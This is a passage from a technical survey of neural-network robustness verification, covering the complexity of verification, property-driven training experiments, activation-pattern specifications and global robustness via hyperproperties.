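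The published construction has a mistake. It computes a clause's value by adding the values of its three parts and capping the sum at 1, so a clause with three true parts rises three times as fast as a clause with one. For the eight possible clauses on three variables, which no assignment can satisfy together, moving all three inputs away from 1/2 at the same rate raises the output with slope 24, while K is 15. LR therefore fails when it should hold. Using the largest of the three values instead of their capped sum repairs the proof. Each clause then rises with a slope of at most 2, and at least one clause always stays at 0 if the list can't be satisfied, so the total slope is at most 2(n − 1).

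Verification can be just as hard for small networks and small balls. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that it is co-NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Earlier proofs needed either many outputs or many layers. Their network has one input for each node of a graph, and each edge adds its weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ| to the output. Setting every input to 0 or 1 splits the nodes into two groups, and the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Deciding whether any split has a positive total is NP-complete. Halving all the inputs halves the output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to 0, and shrinking the ball doesn't make the problem easier.

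Verification also stays hard when the weights aren't exactly balanced. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight and constant. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every network after this change. The proof uses lists of 3-SAT clauses that either can all be satisfied together or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. The gap between the two cases grows with the number of clauses, so the noise almost never hides it. Soltanalian stresses that the result concerns the worst starting network and doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

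SCR is at least as hard to check as CR, since the two coincide for two classes and η = 0.5. *Iterated Narrow Networks* says exact verification with smooth activation functions goes beyond the classical complexity classes, but SCR on a ReLU network is an easier case because softmax comes only at the end. On each linear piece, the sum of exponentials that determines the confidence is convex, so the lowest confidence in an L∞ ball occurs at a corner of some piece. If the weights, ε and η are rational, the scores at that corner are rational too. The confidence can then equal η exactly only if all the scores are equal, so computing enough digits always settles the comparison.

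### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in slightly less than exponential time. Lower bounds on verification time that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported, though Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, points out that they may still be true. The co-NP-completeness results are unaffected because they rely only on reductions between problems, and whether P equals NP is still open.

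The new algorithm gives verifiers no practical benefit. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer can store. The algorithm also covers only 3-SAT and its close relatives, and translating another problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the speedup disappears. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the methods that practical 3-SAT solvers use.

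### Why the properties differ in practice

Co-NP-completeness means each of these properties can be translated into the others with at most polynomial growth, but the translated query may be much harder for a real verifier. Converting SR to CR adds no ReLUs if the values of N(x₀) are inserted as constants. A similar conversion for LR replaces the constant δ with K·|x − x₀|. For an MNIST image, that takes 1,568 ReLUs to compute 784 absolute values and another 783 to find the largest. The first 1,568 all switch at x₀, the centre of the ball, so the verifier can't treat any of them as linear. A solver that accepts conditions linking inputs to outputs doesn't need these extra ReLUs, but many tools don't accept such conditions.

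With ten classes, checking CR requires a lower bound on each of nine score differences, and terms shared by the two scores in a difference cancel. Checking SR requires an upper and a lower bound on each of the ten scores, without this cancellation.

The chosen limit can affect how hard a property is to check more than the choice of property does. In the running example, interval propagation puts yA between 1 and 3, which proves SR with δ = 1. SR with δ = 0.6 also holds, but interval propagation can't prove it without splitting the ball. Properties that hold or fail by a wide margin are usually easier to check than close cases.

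How a network was trained also greatly affects how long verification takes. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), one exact method was fast on networks trained with a certified bound and much slower on ordinary ones. Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change for a network with 300 hidden units. *SoK* (2020) reported that some complete verifiers could handle networks with several thousand units, even though their worst-case time was exponential. Jordan and Dimakis note that mixed-integer solvers, which their exact method for Lipschitz constants uses, also usually run far faster than their worst case.

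## What training for one property does for proving another

LR implies SR when the constants match, so a proof of LR is also a proof of SR. But training for LR may not be a good way to obtain SR, because a trained network seldom fully satisfies the property it was trained for. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* tests this by training networks for one property and then trying to prove others. The paper's first version, *Property-driven Training* (Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues, 2021), reported attacks, and the July 2022 revision added proofs.

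### The networks and the three measures

The experiments use two sets of greyscale images with ten classes each. Fashion MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of clothing, each 28 × 28 pixels. The other set is a reduced collection of German traffic signs, with 12,660 training images and 4,170 test images, each 48 × 48 pixels. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and an output layer that keeps the ten scores between −100 and 100.

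For each dataset, Casadio and colleagues trained a baseline network in the ordinary way and one network each for SCR, SR and LR. For these three, they added a DL2 loss for the property, with a weight of 0.2, to the usual loss. They computed the DL2 loss at an input found by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises a loss and returns to the ball whenever it leaves. All the training used L∞ balls with ε = 0.1, and the other constants were η = 0.52, δ = 10 and K = 10. For CR, they used data augmentation, which adds two altered copies of every image with the original label, instead of training for the property directly.

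The paper measures success in three ways:

- **Constraint satisfaction** is the share of images for which a verifier proves the property.
- **Constraint security** is the share of images for which an attack finds no counterexample.
- **Constraint accuracy** is the share of randomly chosen points in the balls at which the network meets the condition.

An image with a proof automatically passes the other two tests, so on the same images constraint satisfaction can't exceed either of them. The names are easy to confuse because Fischer and colleagues had used "constraint accuracy" for resistance to attack. Random points are a weak test and can be misleading. They gave 100% for SR and over 98% for SCR, and Casadio and colleagues set this measure aside. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, an ordinary MNIST network satisfied SR at 85.64% of random points but at only 0.49%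 of the points an attack chose.

### Results under attack and with proofs

Under attack, the network trained for LR resisted both SR and LR attacks better than the one trained for SR. Training for SCR didn't help against SR attacks, and training for SR didn't help against SCR attacks. Data augmentation did worse than no special training at all. On an 18-layer convolutional network it did beat the baseline, but it still lagged behind the other methods. Ordinary adversarial training gave the best defence against SR and SCR attacks, at a high cost in accuracy on traffic signs:

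| Training | Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | Accuracy, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| SCR | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| SR | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| LR | 86.6% | 93.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| Augmentation with attacked images | 88.8% | 94.5% |

These networks have 100 hidden units. For the proofs, Casadio and colleagues used networks with 30 hidden units and ran Marabou on 200 test images. The figures above therefore indicate how much each kind of training lowers accuracy, but they don't apply to the smaller networks in the next table, which gives the share of Fashion MNIST images with a proof.

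| Property to prove | Baseline | Trained for SCR | Trained for SR | Trained for LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 1.5% | 2% | 2% | 34% |
| SR | 0.5% | 1% | 65.8% | 100% |
| LR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On traffic signs, the network trained for LR satisfied SR for 97% of images. The baseline networks satisfied no property for more than 1.5% of images, and no network satisfied LR for any image.

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* recommends training for LR, the stronger property, when the goal is to prove SR, and avoiding CR and SCR where possible. The second recommendation rests on the earlier arguments about ambiguous images and true labels. It has little support from the table, which contains no proofs of SCR and no network trained for CR.

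Some of the differences in the table are also tiny. With 200 images, 1.5% is three images and 2% is four, so the claim that SCR training improved CR depends on a single image. The paper doesn't explain the figure of 65.8%, which isn't a whole number of images out of 200. It may be 125 out of 190, with ten unfinished queries left out, but that is a guess.

### A stronger property or a smaller limit

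The first recommendation is harder to judge, because LR was not only the stronger kind of property but also had a limit ten times smaller than SR's at the edge of the ball, 1 instead of 10. If a network is roughly linear in the ball and breaks the LR limit, the violation grows with distance, so an attack will tend to end at the edge. The LR loss there is the same as an SR loss with δ = 1.

So the experiment largely compares a network trained for a limit of 1 with one trained for a limit of 10, by testing whether each stays within 10. The first can reach ten times its training limit and still pass. Training a network for SR with δ = 1 would separate the two explanations, but Casadio and colleagues did not do this. If that network also reached 100%, the smaller limit would explain the result, and LR's special treatment of points near the centre would be unnecessary. They also did not train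 for LR with K = 100, which allows the same change at the edge as the original SR.

The smaller limit can also explain the 34% for CR, which Casadio and colleagues say doesn't follow from their theory. SR guarantees CR only where the margin exceeds 2δ. For δ = 10, the margin must exceed 20, which with two classes means a confidence within about two billionths of 1, and few images are likely to reach that. For δ = 1, a margin above 2 is enough. The LR network didn't stay within its limit for any image, but training towards a small limit probably made its scores change much less.

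The practical advice that still holds is to train for a stricter requirement than the one to be proved. Whether that stricter requirement should be Lipschitz robustness (LR) is an open question.

### What a threshold of 0.52 meant

The paper's theory assumes softmax confidences, but the networks in its experiments output bounded scores. SR with δ = 10 must refer to these scores, because two confidences never differ by more than 1, so SR on confidences would hold for every image. If SCR used the same scores, training only required the true class to score above 0.52, whatever the other classes scored.

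That requirement doesn't imply CR, because a network can meet it by adding a constant to every score, which changes no prediction. On this reading, the SCR column provides no evidence about the value of training for a property stronger than CR.

In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) explicitly apply SCR to raw scores. They call CR the stronger property, but neither implies the other in this form. For example, if the true class scores −1 and every other class scores −3, CR holds and SCR fails. Their MNIST results suggest that SCR on raw scores is easy to satisfy. With a threshold of 0.7 and ε = 0.1, their best training method led to proofs for 93.4% of images, and accuracy was 97.5%, against 97.6% for the baseline.

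### Why no network passed Lipschitz robustness

The row of zeros for LR has several possible causes, and one is that the networks may really violate the property. If a network's steepest score rises by 50 per unit of L∞ distance, its output changes by at most 5 within the ball, so it satisfies SR with δ = 10 but violates LR with K = 10. A network can therefore score 100% for SR and 0% for LR without any error by the verifier.

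The encoding alone could also produce a zero, if the solver returned the centre of the ball as a false counterexample for every image. Another possible cause is the formula for LR in the first version of the paper, which measures the distance from N(x) to the label y instead of to N(x₀). At the centre, where the limit is 0, the network's output would then have to equal the label exactly, which hardly any network would achieve. But the accompanying text describes a comparison with the original output, so the formula may be a mistake that was not carried into the proofs.

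The paper says that none of the networks satisfied LR, but its conclusion gives a different interpretation, that LR is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou. The percentages show only that there were no proofs of LR. A network with a constant output satisfies LR for every K, so running the same query on one would be a simple check. If that network failed too, the encoding would be at fault.

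The 100-unit network trained for Lipschitz robustness (LR) was the only one with some resistance to LR attacks, which is weak evidence that the networks weren't all equally bad.

### Later results without proofs

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* trained a small convolutional network for SR on MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and a much tighter δ of 0.05. Resistance to attack rose from 0.49% to 92.38% with DL2, while accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. Training with a fuzzy logic gave almost the same resistance, 92.18%, but accuracy fell to 86.27%. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever of the last ten epochs had the best combined result on the test set.

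The same study trained its drone controller for LR with K = 0.3. Resistance to attack rose from 0% to 71.88% with DL2 and to 93.75% with a fuzzy logic. But the typical error also grew, from about 3% of the controller's output range to 15% and 18%, respectively. A controller can satisfy LR by responding less to every input, which may also make it steer worse.

Neither experiment included proofs. The paper warns that training with such losses gives almost no formal guarantees and suggests borrowing ideas from certified training.

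### Later results with proofs

The study by Flinkow and colleagues is a closer successor, because it uses both attacks and Marabou, and it repeats each experiment with five random seeds. The networks are deliberately small, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels, and each query has a 30-second limit. The study's main aim is to compare ways of turning a logical property into a loss, including a new one called Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL).

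QLL differs from DL2 in two respects that matter here. For a requirement a ≤ b, the DL2 loss stops at 0 once the network meets the requirement. QLL uses a − b, which becomes negative and continues to reward a larger gap. For "P and Q", where the losses of the parts are u and v, QLL uses

(1/p) · log(exp(pu) + exp(pv)).

This is a smooth approximation of the larger loss, and it approaches that loss as p grows. Training therefore puts more weight on the worse violation but still gives some to the other.

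The next table gives average results for CR on MNIST at ε = 0.2. An attack also needs a loss to maximise. "Own attack" derives this loss from the same logic as training, and "QLL attack" derives it from QLL for every network.

| Training | Accuracy | Resisted own attack | Resisted QLL attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
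| Gödel fuzzy logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Product fuzzy logic | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The networks trained with fuzzy logics look the most robust when attacked using their own training losses, but they are almost as easy to fool as the baseline. Those losses become flat where the network satisfies the property, so an attack that starts there has no gradient to follow. This weakens another suggestion from Casadio and colleagues, that measuring constraint security takes little computation and can guide tuning before one attempts proofs. It can do this only if the attack uses a loss that still has a gradient towards violations. Comparing several attack losses would be a sensible precaution.

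SCR gives a cleaner test of whether letting the loss keep falling after the requirement is met helps verification, because SCR contains no "and" or "or". On MNIST at ε = 0.1, networks trained with DL2 resisted all the attacks generated against them, but Marabou proved the property for only 24.2% of images, compared with 93.4% for networks trained with QLL. STL, whose loss also continues below 0, gave exactly the same result as QLL. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the range of the loss and the absence of flat regions both contribute. Plausibly, an attack during training misses the worst point in the ball, and extra margin at the point it does find makes up for some of the difference.

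Proving the property in a smaller ball than the one used for training has a similar effect. At ε = 0.1, half the training radius, the share of images with a proof of CR rises from 10.4% to 38.6% for DL2. Proofs are generally easier in smaller balls, but the baseline stays at 0% for both radii, so the training made a difference. These results support the advice to train for more than one intends to prove, although they don't involve LR.

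A less demanding property can also be much easier to prove. On Fashion MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues required every item of clothing to score higher for its true class than for any footwear class, and every item of footwear to score higher for its true class than for any clothing class. This property allows a shirt to be confused with a coat. At ε = 0.1, they proved it for up to 97.4% of images after QLL training, compared with 31.0% for DL2 and 19.0% for the baseline. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 84.4%.

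The results vary widely between runs. For CR on MNIST, the standard deviation of the proved share is 23.2 points for QLL and 21.6 for DL2. Since DL2's average is only 10.4%, most of it probably comes from one successful run. Casadio and colleagues describe one network per dataset and training method, so we don't know how much the 34% for CR or the 65.8% for SR would vary with another seed.

Flinkow and colleagues also gave every logic the same training settings, which is fair in one sense, but some logics might do better with their own. The claim that QLL is consistently the best is a little too strong, because it ties with STL on SCR. They always try to prove the property they trained for, so they don't repeat the comparison across properties that makes the 2022 experiment interesting.

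### Training and verifying different properties

Even if an experiment uses one name for a property throughout, the training loss and the verification query may express different conditions. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe this as a gap between separate pipelines. People usually write the loss in a machine learning framework and the query in a solver's format, and no tool checks that the two agree. Affeldt and colleagues say that translating properties into losses by hand causes major discrepancies, and they cite Casadio and colleagues as evidence. The uncertainty over η = 0.52 in that study is one example. Another is the drone experiment of Kessler and colleagues, who trained for LR but verified a substitute with a limit of K/ε.

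Such mistakes are easy to make, and *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* contains one. It uses the ACAS Xu property about a distant, slow aircraft to show how its method turns a specification into a region for training. The property applies when the other aircraft flies at no more than 60 feet per second, but the worked example lists 60 as a lower bound, so the region contains only aircraft flying at 60 feet per second or faster. No result depends on this, because the study didn't train an ACAS Xu network. But an attack on that region would search the wrong situations, and the training loss wouldn't reveal the mistake.

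Cordeiro and colleagues want people to write the specification once, in a language that a compiler translates into both a loss and a verification query. Vehicle is designed to work this way. That would prevent inconsistent definitions and misplaced bounds, but people would still have to choose sensible values for δ and K. The network may also change between training and verification. Verifiers usually read it in an exchange format called ONNX, whose documentation describes convolution in one sentence without defining it mathematically.

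Even when the translation is correct, a low loss doesn't prove the property. The loss is computed at the points an attack happened to find, and Flinkow and colleagues have no theorem showing that a sufficiently low loss guarantees the property throughout the ball. *SMiLE*, by Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, instead aims to provably enforce global properties, which don't depend on a set of data points.

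## Whether balls around known data points are enough

All four versions of local robustness are defined around known inputs. If a verifier proves one of them for every image in a test set, the proofs cover only a small ball around each image. Some researchers think this is too little, whichever version is used.

### How far apart the data points are

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call the usual approach "data as specification" and compare it to overfitting. They measured the L∞ distance between each pair of MNIST images with the same label. In each class, even the closest pair was much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 competition. Proofs for balls of that size around all the training images would therefore cover none of the test images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural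 Networks*, report that the two closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart and that most images are much further from their nearest neighbour.

Better verifiers can't close this gap by proving robustness on larger balls. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. A classifier assigns that image only one class, so it can't be robust at radius 0.5 around images of two different digits. Yet moving a pen stroke by a pixel or two can turn some pixels from almost black to almost white, putting the new image at a distance close to 1 from the original. Many images of the same digit therefore lie outside each other's balls, however good the network is.

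### Activation patterns as a specification

Geng and colleagues propose to describe a class by an activation pattern, which lists some hidden units that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the others free. To find a pattern for a digit, they run the network on all the training images of that digit. With δ = 0.99, the pattern lists a unit as active if it is active for at least 99% of these images, and as inactive if it is active for at most 1%. A lower δ adds more units, so fewer inputs match.

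The verifier then checks whether every input that matches the pattern gets the right class. In the running example, if both hidden units are inactive, yA is 0 and class B wins. This proves class B for every input in the unbounded region x1 ≤ −|x2|, without using any data point. If both units are active, yA is 2·x1, so A wins at (1, 0) but B wins at (0.5, 0), and the pattern is too coarse to prove either class.

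On MNIST, the choice of δ makes a large difference. The table adds up the published counts for all ten digits.

| δ | Test images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, the solver Marabou proved that the network classifies every input matching the pattern as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) match the pattern. Geng and colleagues present this as 84% of the MNIST data, but the figure covers only the digit 1. They also proved that no input can match the patterns of two digits at δ = 0.99, but at δ = 1.00 they could construct an input that matches both patterns for any two digits.

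A pattern can also be combined with a ball, so that the property covers only the inputs in the ball that match the pattern. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST queries from the competition that had known counterexamples. Using the patterns for δ = 0.99, they proved all seven at ε = 0.05 and six at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they used δ = 0.9 and tried to rule out only one rival class per image. They verified three of seven images at ε = 0.12, ten times the original radius.

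These larger radii don't mean that the networks resist larger attacks, because the adversarial examples are still in the ball. The new property excludes them only because they don't match the pattern. This helps against attacks on a deployed network only if the system also checks inputs against the pattern and rejects those that don't match. At δ = 0.99, such a system would reject about a fifth of ordinary test images.

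Taking the specification from the network under test is also somewhat circular. If the network has learned to recognise a 1 by the wrong features, its pattern for 1 will contain those features, and the proof will still succeed. Marabou proved that inputs which the network processes like a typical 1 are classified as 1. Geng and colleagues still depend on labelled images to establish whether those inputs really are ones.

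Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, try to make the patterns cover a larger region. Many units in a pattern contribute nothing to the proof, and each one shrinks the region. Their basic method removes one unit at a time, calls the verifier Marabou, and puts the unit back if the proof fails. The result is minimal in that no remaining unit can be removed, though a different order of removal may give a different pattern. Because this takes one verifier call per unit, they also give two other versions. One tests random samples of units. The other uses adversarial examples to guess which units are essential and calls the verifier only at the end.

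They illustrate the gain on one region of ACAS Xu inputs, where the advice in one kind of head-on encounter is "weak left". Balls proved robust around three reference points cover 4.23% of this region. A pattern that the three points share covers 10.61%, a pattern learned from the whole region covers 26.36%, and removing unnecessary units raises this to 32.43%. About two thirds of the region remains unproved, even though the system has only five inputs. For the image network VGG-19, they could estimate patterns but not verify them.

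### When distance doesn't track meaning

Another complaint is about the region's shape. Albarghouthi points out that rotating an image takes it outside the usual Lp balls, and that Lp distances make little sense for natural language or source code. A network's verdict should not change when "delightful" is replaced with "enjoyable" in a film review, or when a line of code that has no effect is added to malware. A small Lp ball around the network's numerical encoding of a text may not contain the encoding of any other text. The competition's benchmarks for camera movement, sheared digits and reworded sentences use other shapes for this reason, but each shape has to be constructed separately.

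For text, an obvious alternative is the Levenshtein or edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, apply the Lipschitz approach to this distance. They bound how much one edit can change the output of a convolutional text classifier, so the classifier's margin gives a number of edits that cannot change the classification. As *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains, they train the network by dividing each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which gives the whole network a constant of at most 1. This makes certification about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods.

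On AG-News, a collection of news articles, the certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. An earlier method, *CERT-ED* (2024), smooths a classifier by randomly deleting parts of the text. Its proof shows that, for a given number of edits, replacements are the worst case.

Edit distance suits typing errors and attackers who imitate them, but it doesn't track meaning much better than L∞ does. Changing one letter turns "it is now safe" into "it is not safe", while most synonyms are many edits apart.

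If no distance separates harmless changes from meaningful ones, someone could judge the counterexamples instead. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines an oracle as a function that gives each image the set of labels a domain expert would accept. A counterexample is a real error if the network's answer is outside this set, and a false positive otherwise. In one example, a handwritten 0 also looks like a 6, and after a small change the network answers 6, which violates CR but is a reasonable reading.

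Experts can't look at thousands of images, so the study uses a vote among other networks. A label counts as acceptable if three of nine networks agree on it for MNIST, or four of thirteen for CIFAR-10. The study reports that 6.9% of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples on MNIST and 1.95% on CIFAR-10 were false positives, but these figures match only one network and radius for each dataset. Over all the published counts, the rates are 5.7% and 3.4%.

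Afzal and colleagues then inspected the images for that one MNIST case by eye. Of the 48 counterexamples that the vote had classed as false positives, 13 were real errors, and of the 647 it had classed as errors, 44 were false positives. That makes 79 false positives among 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. The vote had identified only 35 of the 79, so it is a poor substitute for human inspection.

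The study also changed the query so that the network may give any label that the vote accepts for the original image. For the same network and radius, this raised the number of images with a proof only from 294 to 307, out of 993. Nearly nine in ten of the counterexamples that a person checked were real errors. The study concludes that ordinary local robustness is too conservative, but these counts suggest that the problem is minor on these datasets.

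### Why global robustness can't simply mean "everywhere"

The direct remedy for anchoring is to require robustness everywhere, not just around known data points. In its naive form, this global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that this forces the network to give all inputs the same class. The argument resembles Wurm's against requiring CR everywhere. On a straight line between two inputs of different classes, the class has to change somewhere, and two points just either side of the change violate the property. In the running example, (0.61, 0) gets class A and (0.59, 0) gets class B.

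A requirement that nearby inputs get the same class fails near decision boundaries, so a definition meant to hold everywhere has to make an exception for inputs there. GloRo does this by letting the network abstain on them. A bound on the change in output can hold everywhere, as LR with K = 2 does in the running example.

Athavale and colleagues excuse inputs on which the network is unsure. Their 2024 definition requires, for all inputs x and x′ within ε of each other, that

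if the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ get the same class.

Fairness fits the same definition if two people count as close when they differ only in a sensitive attribute. The verifier Marabou checks the property on two copies of the network placed side by side, so that one run of the pair represents two runs of the original. A binary search then finds the lowest threshold κ at which the property holds.

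In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) found this definition too strict because networks that seem secure can fail it. Their symmetric version applies only if the confidence is above κ at both inputs. In the running example with ε = 0.25, the margin can change by at most 0.5 between two nearby inputs. The original definition therefore holds with κ = 0.622, the confidence at a margin of 0.5. Under the symmetric version, a margin of 0.25 on each side of the boundary is enough, so κ can be as low as 0.562.

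The symmetric version applies relaxed robustness around every confident input instead of around chosen ones. It would not protect a system that acts on every answer, because a small change to the input could still turn a confident correct answer into an unconfident wrong one.

### Verifying two runs at once

A property that compares two runs is a hyperproperty, and it is harder to check than a property of one run. In the running example, if x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, interval propagation puts yA between 0 and 3. Analysing two runs separately therefore shows only that their outputs differ by at most 3, however close the inputs are. Tracking the difference between the runs gives a tighter bound. If the inputs differ by at most 0.01 in each coordinate, then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each differ by at most 0.02. A ReLU never magnifies a difference, so yA differs by at most 0.04.

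The 2026 method of Athavale and colleagues tracks the possible values in each of two runs through the network, and the possible differences between the runs. It describes each of these three sets by a zonotope, a shape that records which quantities vary together. They report that the earlier method scaled to 15 ReLUs, while theirs handles networks with 500 ReLUs, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. The tests included a particle classifier from CERN and a network that recognises human activity from wearable sensors.

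Boetius and Leue take a different approach that uses existing verifiers. They build one small auxiliary network that turns a list of numbers into a pair of nearby inputs, and another that examines the two outputs. For a global version of SR, the first takes an input x and an offset of at most ε per coordinate, adds them, and moves the result back into the permitted range if necessary. The network under test then processes both inputs. The second auxiliary network computes δ minus the largest change in any output, which is negative exactly when the property fails. The auxiliary networks aren't trained, and they express the conditions exactly. The method can also express monotonicity and Lipschitz continuity, which addresses the complaint of Alberti and colleagues that the old query format couldn't compare two runs. However, it doesn't make such queries easier to answer, and Boetius and Leue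 say that specialised techniques are still necessary.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supply one in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. Their program, SABRE, uses branch and bound, but it splits on whether the difference between a unit's values in the two runs is positive or negative, rather than on whether a ReLU is active. The property is again a global SR, limited to pairs of inputs inside a given box. SABRE remains incomplete because such a split doesn't make the ReLUs themselves linear.

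SABRE was tested on 817 problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 units. An existing method without splitting solved 115 of them and SABRE solved another 204, for a total of about 39%. On four of the five benchmarks, SABRE solved more problems than splitting on single units did. On CIFAR-10 it solved 23, while two versions of single-unit splitting solved 28 and 31.

For the image networks, however, the box is small, extending at most 12/256 from a chosen image, and SABRE compares pairs inside it that are up to 3/256 apart. This property is stronger than SR at the image because it covers all such pairs, not just those that include the centre, but it is still limited to inputs near a data point. Only the ACAS Xu problems use ranges with a physical meaning, and the two methods together solved 109 of those 230 problems.

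### Robust for most pairs

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that local robustness is too weak and too strong at once. It says nothing about inputs that nobody selected, and around a selected input it forbids failures that may be too unlikely to matter when there is no attacker. They replace "for all" by a probability. If x and x′ are independent draws from the distribution of real inputs, a network is probabilistically robust when

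Pr( ‖N(x′) − N(x)‖ ≤ K·|x′ − x|, given that |x′ − x| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − p,

where p is the failure rate one is willing to accept. This is LR for most nearby pairs.

The algorithm in the 2019 paper also begins with two copies of the network. It works backwards from the violated condition to a set of regions that contains every pair of inputs that could cause a violation. The regions also contain pairs that don't cause one, so the algorithm samples pairs inside them to estimate the probability of a violation. It concentrates on the rare failures, corrects for that in the average, and adds up the estimated probabilities. Because it relies on sampling, the result is an estimate and not a proof. The paper has no experiments.

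The definition also needs a known input distribution, which nobody has for photographs. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution instead, but then the probability describes that distribution and not real use. Images also tend to be far apart. If the closest two of 10,000 MNIST test images are 0.33 apart, two random digits will almost never be within 0.1 of each other, so for images the definition would describe an event that hardly ever occurs. It makes more sense when the input consists of a few physical measurements.

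### The reply from defenders of local robustness

Mangal later co-wrote *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), which defends the property he had criticised. He and his colleagues argue that robustness in Lp balls is a minimal requirement for networks in security-critical uses, and that certificates end the cycle in which a new attack defeats each new defence. They add that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not fundamentally conflict. The two papers are compatible because his earlier paper is about settings without an attacker.

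"Minimal requirement" here means that a local counterexample can also refute a global property. If a network gives two inputs within ε of each other different classes and is more than κ confident about one of them, the pair refutes the 2024 definition of global robustness for that κ. One of the traffic sign networks changed its classification of a speed limit sign from 80 to 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence, so it fails the global property at that radius for every κ below 0.9999. Refuting a global property with a local query can take much less computation than proving it with a global verifier.

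Local proofs also scale further:

| Study | What the proofs cover | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Athavale and colleagues, 2024 | All confident inputs | 15 ReLUs |
| Athavale and colleagues, 2026 | All confident inputs | 500 ReLUs |
| Fukuda and colleagues | Pairs in a small box around an image | 9,518 units |
| Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen | Balls around test images | 7,144 ReLUs |

The competition's local queries go well beyond this, up to VGGNet16 with 138 million parameters.

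A more direct answer to Geng and colleagues is that certified accuracy is a statistic, not meant to cover new images with balls around old ones. If the test images are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive, the share that passes estimates the share of future inputs that would pass. For the CNN-7 network, certified accuracy was 66.04% on 10,000 images, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. With 100 images, as in several of the studies above, the margin is about 9 points. The estimate can't identify which future inputs will pass, and it fails if the inputs in use come from a different distribution. It also requires test data that researchers haven't already used for tuning.

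Estimates of this kind take many queries. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen reduce the computation with BaVerLy, a program that verifies several balls together. It analyses each ball separately up to an intermediate layer, then analyses a small group jointly from there on. Merging the balls at the input would not work, because the images are too far apart and the merged region would contain too much else. BaVerLy groups balls whose centres have similar activation patterns, so it relies on the same regularity as Geng and colleagues do. If the joint proof fails, the solver identifies one suspect ball, which BaVerLy checks alone while the rest of the group continues. BaVerLy learns a good group size during the run.

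On sets of 100 images of the same class, this was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the balls one by one. The largest speedup cut the time from about 24 hours to 6. BaVerLy is sound and complete, so the answers are the same. A speedup of two to four times makes estimates faster to compute but does little to increase the size of networks that can be verified.

A system can also certify each input as it arrives, which requires neither known data points nor a label. Suppose an attacker has changed a genuine image by at most ε, and the system certifies the altered image at radius ε. The genuine image lies in that ball, so the network gives both images the same class. That class may still be wrong, but only if the network would also misclassify the genuine image.

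For this use, speed matters more than completeness. Verifying images one by one took between about one and twenty minutes per image in the BaVerLy experiments, while a network with a known Lipschitz constant needs a single run per image. The system also needs a plan for inputs that fail verification, which could be a third of all inputs for a network with a certified accuracy of 66%.

### Evidence that would decide between them

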